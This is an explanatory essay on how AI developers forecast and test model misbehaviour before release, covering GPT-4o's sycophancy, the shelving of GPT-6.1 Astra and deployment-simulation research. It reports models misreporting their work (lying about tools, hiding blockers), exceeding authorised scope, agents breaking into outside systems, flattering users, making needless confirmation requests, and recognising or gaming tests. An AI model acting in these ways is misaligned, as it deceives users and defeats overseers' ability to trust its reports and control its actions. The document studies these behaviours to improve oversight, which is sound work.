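Averages can also hide where an improvement comes from. Suppose users rate 1,000 replies from each version, 900 about routine tasks and 100 about personal decisions. Both versions get a thumbs-up on 80% of the routine replies. On personal decisions, the old version gets 70% and the new one gets 90% because it flatters people. That flattery accounts for the entire rise in overall approval, from 79% to 81%, which makes the new version win the comparison.

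The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training, which had used thumbs-up data as a reward. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Measuring thumbs-up again could confirm that training had raised approval, but was unlikely to reveal that approval was the wrong target.

Such a test can make sycophancy more common among released updates than among the candidates. If 10% of candidate updates are sycophantic, and 90% of those pass the A/B test compared with 60% of the others, then about 14% of the updates that pass are sycophantic.

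### No measurement, no predicted rate

OpenAI's release process had no test that specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the process.

If none of the tests detects sycophancy, each misses 100% of it, and multiplying the miss rates predicts that sycophancy will be as common after testing as before. Nobody had measured how common it was before testing, so there was no predicted failure rate, which is easy to mistake for a predicted rate of zero.

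The rule of three doesn't help either, because a trial counts only if someone checked it for the failure in question. Ten thousand coding answers graded only on whether the code works count as zero trials for sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations included some tests of behaviour and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch the problem.

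### What happened after release

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

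The release reached far more people than the A/B test, whose size OpenAI gives only as a small number of users. Scale alone can reveal a rare problem. For example, if one user in 10,000 gets a reply bad enough to complain about publicly, a test with 5,000 users has a 61% chance of producing no complaints. A release to 100 million people would produce about 10,000.

The public evidence shows what kind of behaviour occurred but not how often. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. People who post such complaints are not a random sample of users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives an outside account, but it also relies on publicly reported information.

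Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a system failure. The second post is unusually open about the decision, but neither post gives a predicted rate of sycophancy, an observed rate, or figures from the A/B test. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and nothing it has published about the episode distinguishes a problem affecting 0.1% of them (500,000 people) from one affecting 10% (50 million).

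### Should the experts have stopped it?

In hindsight, only the experts' unease pointed to the problem. Waiting would have done little harm, since the previous version still worked and OpenAI was able to return to it. The case for stopping the launch is therefore strong, and OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention.

But the warning was much vaguer at the time than it looks now. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A company that blocked every update its staff found slightly odd might release very little. If, for example, one update in ten had a serious behavioural problem, and experts felt uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones, they would flag 8 bad updates and 27 good ones out of every 100. Only 23% of the flagged updates would be bad.

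The real figures could be better or worse. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, and five major updates in GPT-4o's first year are too few to estimate that rate.

Even a warning that is right only 23% of the time is a good reason to run another test. OpenAI could have given both versions 200 prompts in which users describe bad plans, and had people count the replies that endorsed the plans. If the old version endorsed 20 and the new one 60, the difference would be far too large to be chance. The main difficulty was knowing what to test for, but staff had already discussed sycophancy as a risk, so it was an obvious candidate. The experts' impressions were probably too vague to justify cancelling the update, but they justified delaying it for a test like this.

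### The revised rules

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on indirect measurements or people's impressions even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would list known limitations even when announcing small updates.

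The promise brings OpenAI closer to requiring a model to pass every test, a rule that produces fewer false passes and more false alarms. But OpenAI named no cut-offs, so outsiders cannot tell how much sycophancy or how many uneasy experts would stop a launch.

Evidence that OpenAI measured sycophancy afterwards is uneven. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* lists four sections in the public Safety Evaluations Hub that OpenAI launched later that month: harmful content, attempts to bypass safeguards, hallucinations, and which instructions a model prioritizes. None was about sycophancy. OpenAI did report a sycophancy test in its GPT-5 system card that August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceiving users, obeying restrictions and simulated conversations about mental health, but no heading in its safety and alignment chapters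 mentions sycophancy. Another section may include a test for it.

There is better evidence that a model's behaviour can now lead OpenAI to hold it back. In September 2026, OpenAI listed a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that comes before staff may use a model internally. Later that month, the company held back a finished model because of its behaviour.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first.

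As in 2025, the tests gave conflicting results, but this time OpenAI gave priority to the behavioural tests. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model could complete challenging tasks from start to finish without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. A test that rewards only finished tasks would favour a model that exceeds its scope, much as the A/B test favoured one that flatters.

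The decision fits the 2025 promise, which named deception as a possible reason to block a launch, but it is weaker evidence that the promise caused the decision. OpenAI was under heavy pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems during testing, and it might have held the model back under the old rules too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the decision as one of the ways the company is slowing the development and release of its models.

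Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

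The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", apparently about this behaviour. One of the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1 was also how it reported its work. OpenAI evidently tolerates some decline from one model to the next, but its public statements about GPT-6.1 give no rates that would show how much decline it accepts.

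GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so the two models may behave differently in use even where their test scores are similar.

The decision on GPT-6.1 cannot show whether the tests were calibrated, because a model that nobody outside the company uses has no public failure rate. If the tests implied that it would deceive users in 2% of tasks, the true figure might have been 0.2% or 10%. OpenAI can compare predictions with outcomes only for the models it releases, which are mostly those with low predicted rates. Its tests could therefore be accurate for released models but greatly overestimate the failure rates of blocked ones.

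Internal use could fill part of this gap. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches outside customers. Counting the failures that occur during employee use would provide some data even on models that are never released, although employees give a model different work from the public. The comparison would also need a forecast of how often each kind of failure would occur, written down before anyone saw the results.

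## Forecasts of AI misbehaviour checked after release

OpenAI had already recorded forecasts of this kind for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, and later compared them with its behaviour in real use. The forecasts came from *deployment simulation*, in which a new model answers messages that people originally sent to an older one. Williams and colleagues published the predicted and observed rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so readers can see how accurate each forecast was.

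### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, old and new, and count how often it flags a reply. This rate is the forecast.
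5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

For example, if GPT-5.4 answers 100,000 messages that people sent to GPT-5.2 and the grader flags 25 of its replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation doesn't show how the user would have responded. In preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the estimates.

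The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover honesty problems, such as inventing search results. The graders were copies of GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each category.

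### Two simpler forecasts

The simulation was compared with two other forecasting methods. One assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI relies on for system cards and launch decisions. The test consists of real messages that led earlier models to misbehave and covers nine of the categories of disallowed content.

Challenging Prompts and real conversations give very different rates for the same category:

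| GPT-5.4 | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | Simulation's forecast, per 100,000 | Observed in real use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |

Suppose a company allows harassment in at most 1% of replies. GPT-5.4's rate is 21 times that limit on Challenging Prompts but about a sixteenth of it in real use. No single conversion factor would correct the test rates for every category, because the test rate is about 330 times the real one for harassment and 60 times for sexual content.

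Williams and colleagues therefore converted the test scores separately for each category. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the score and the real rate for the three previous models, then used it to estimate the rate for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line. For non-violent crime, the score of zero gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the observed rate.

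### Which forecasts came true

In the nine shared categories, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it produced no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. It predicted a direction in the other ten cases and was right in seven. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

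Predicting the size of a rate is harder. The table shows the five categories that at least doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and two others:

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
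| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The least accurate was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

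Over 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changed. The typical error is about 1.5-fold for both. A high correlation doesn't establish calibration either, since forecasts that were all exactly three times too low would have a correlation of 1.

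### Against the rivals

For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed outcome. If p is the forecast rate and q the observed one, then

score = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

A lower score is better, and the score is lowest when p = q. Errors in common categories count for more. Predicting half the true rate raises the score about 100 times as much when that rate is 300 per 100,000 as when it is 3 per 100,000.

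The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The analyses of the three earlier models are weaker evidence, because the researchers did them in retrospect.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes. One had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was, and the other had understated GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which hurt the no-change forecast. The win counts in the table come from Williams and colleagues:

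| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Better than no change | p-value | Better than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April, after the improvements | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April, with the mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, the difference in each category is equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of those favour the simulation at least as much as the observed result does, so p = 24/512 = 0.047. Williams and colleagues warn against calling this a confirmation, since they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts they completed before the release did not clearly beat Challenging Prompts.

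The simulation also failed to beat the no-change forecast overall, but this result depends heavily on two common categories. The simulation would have had the better average score if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have been much further behind if lying about tools were excluded.

The researchers point out that the simulation did better where rates changed more. It had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, compared with three of the other nine. But this division favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition off by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less in the second. Nobody knows before release which group a category will be in.

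Still, a company can't base a release decision on the no-change forecast, which never predicts that a model will get worse. The simulation predicted at least a doubling from GPT-5.2's real rate in only one category, lying about tools, which did triple. If OpenAI had investigated only the categories with such a prediction, it would have missed four others that doubled. The no-change forecast would have missed all five.

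### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a third measurement after the release. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, but in the test environment. If "replay" is the rate of misbehaviour in that run, then

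forecast / observed = (forecast / replay) × (replay / observed)

The first factor compares different conversations in the same environment. The second compares the same kind of conversations in different environments.

Because the factors multiply, errors in them can cancel out. Suppose GPT-5.2's users raised a risky subject twice as often as GPT-5.4's users do, which doubles the forecast, but the test environment elicits only half as much misbehaviour as the real product. The forecast will then be exactly right. If OpenAI fixes the test environment, the next forecast will be twice the observed rate.

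For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Changed conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator hacking forecast, and the environment must explain a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed. This is encouraging because a company can repair its own software but can't control what users will ask.

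A company could also estimate the environment's error before release by replaying the old model and comparing its simulated rate with its real rate. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same proportion gives 54, which is much closer to the observed 63.4. But the same correction worsens the forecast for sexual content. Across the nine categories with published figures, it improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged, so the environment's error evidently varies from model to model.

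The accuracy of a forecast also depends on which conversations are sampled. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations in future.

### One grader for both rates

Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable. If OpenAI replaced a grader in between, it couldn't tell a change in the model from a change in the grader's strictness. The graders had changed since GPT-5's system card, so the researchers had to recompute GPT-5's scores on Challenging Prompts.

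However, using the same grader before and after release can bias both measurements in the same way. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 200 of every 100,000 replies and the grader misses half of them. The forecast and the observed rate will both be about 100 per 100,000, so the forecast will look well calibrated even though it is half the true rate.

False positives can also hide changes. If a grader catches every bad reply but wrongly flags 20 in every 100,000 good ones, the grader formula for attack success rates gives a measured rate of about 25 per 100,000 when the true rate is 5, and about 30 when it is 10. The measured rate therefore rises by only a fifth when the misbehaviour doubles.

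Graders sometimes mark allowed responses as failures. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. If real users make the same requests, a grader with this fault will count the responses as failures in both the forecast and the observed rate.

Some categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. A future model that reasons less openly could fabricate just as often but appear more honest in both measurements.

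People could check the grader by reading samples of replies. False positives are easy to find among the flagged replies, but finding misses takes a lot of reading. If the grader misses 100 bad replies in 100,000, someone has to read about 1,000 unflagged replies to find one.

### Searching for unknown failures

The third step, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, addresses the problem behind the GPT-4o release, where no test tracked sycophancy. (None of the 20 categories is sycophancy as such, although two come close: reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance.)

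The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new misaligned behaviour in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. They chose this limit by assuming that their automated search finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at the limit occurs 20 times on average and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. If there are up to ten new behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

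OpenAI found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, as predicted, but the calculation depends on the assumption about the search. The only evidence for that assumption is that the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of these releases, so it was probably among the easiest to find.

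### Tests that look like tests

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. To see how recognisable various tests are, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade its work.

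| | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests | almost 100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Ability tests | 98.9–100% | none | 0.8–29% |

The simulation looks almost exactly like real use. The other tests are often recognisable by their format, such as exam questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out what ChatGPT could do.

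A transcript can be recognisable as a test even if the model didn't recognise the test while taking it. The 26.8% comes from a group of 15 tests for scheming, and about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts came from just one of them, a test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 44% of that test's transcripts but never did in eight of the other 14 tests, though it may have noticed without writing it down.

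It is also unclear whether models behave better or worse when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often engage in metagaming respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is watching. One possible explanation is that a model that thinks it is taking a test of ability will push past a warning to finish the task. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though their rates were wrong.

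### Public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to older models. On average, forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models misbehaved less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

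Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and called the predictions "surprisingly accurate", which is fair given the age of the conversations. But 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 is compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Errors were also about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to tool use, which is rare in WildChat.

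Outside testers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader modestly raised the average error in the misalignment categories, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies on WildChat, using an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that appear in both, the order closely matched that of Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model and could share that bias. Nobody can check the ranking unless the companies publish their models' real rates of misbehaviour.

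### Failures too rare to sample

In OpenAI's experiments, the simulation can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily. If a quick classifier can pick out the 1% of conversations that contain most of the failures, researchers can replay all of those and a hundredth of the rest, then count each failure in that hundredth 100 times. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling but have not yet tried it.

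Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the test requests that are most likely to produce a bad reply. They convert each request's probability p of a bad reply to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score is close to a straight line at the high end. If ψ(n) is the score that one request in n exceeds, then

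ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger n. Solving for the probability gives

p(n) = exp(−exp((ln n + b)/a))

Since a is negative, p(n) increases with n. In practice, each tenfold increase in n multiplies ln p by the same fraction. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply (ln p = −13.8), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000 (ln p = −9.2). The fraction is then two thirds, and the forecast continues as follows:

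| Number of requests | Chance of a bad reply to the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The total risk can be high even if no single request is very dangerous, because small chances add up over many requests, as they do over repeated attacks.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. For four Claude models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten were wrong by at least 3,000-fold on average.

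The new method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of about 250-fold. The bell curve underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses the same instructions worded differently. A smaller experiment sampled at least 100 whole replies per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. The average error was only about 1.5-fold. Sampling whole replies is closer to measuring real misuse, but it takes a lot of computation, and a reply can contain the key term without being useful.

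Like Learn-then-Test, the method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it may fail against attackers who adapt. It also fits its line to only ten scores, so one unusual request can change the line considerably. The researchers checked it on at most about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, but a popular model may receive millions of times as many.

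### Later forecasts and whole stacks

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used coding agents. For each session, the simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

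When the tool simulator had all this help, a GPT-5.4 judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. Without the help, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked flaws that another model would notice. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in its original sessions and when it repeated them in the simulation, which is better evidence that the simulation is realistic.

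The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories of internal coding work. Before release, OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content in representative ChatGPT conversations. It does not appear to have published a comparison of either forecast with what happened after release. OpenAI reported that the next model, GPT-5.6, had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though still at a low rate.

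Deployment simulation forecasts the behaviour of a complete system without using the error rates of its separate layers. In the WildChat comparison, for example, the replies passed through the same safety systems as they would in ChatGPT. A low forecast failure rate does not show whether two safeguards each stopped different failures or one stopped them all.

OpenAI now describes four layers of protection and judges at each stage whether they are sufficient together. To turn that judgement into a forecast, it could run each layer separately on the same simulated conversations and record which failures each one misses. The share of conversations in which all four miss the same failure would be the predicted failure rate for the combined layers, and the individual records would show how often different layers miss the same failures.
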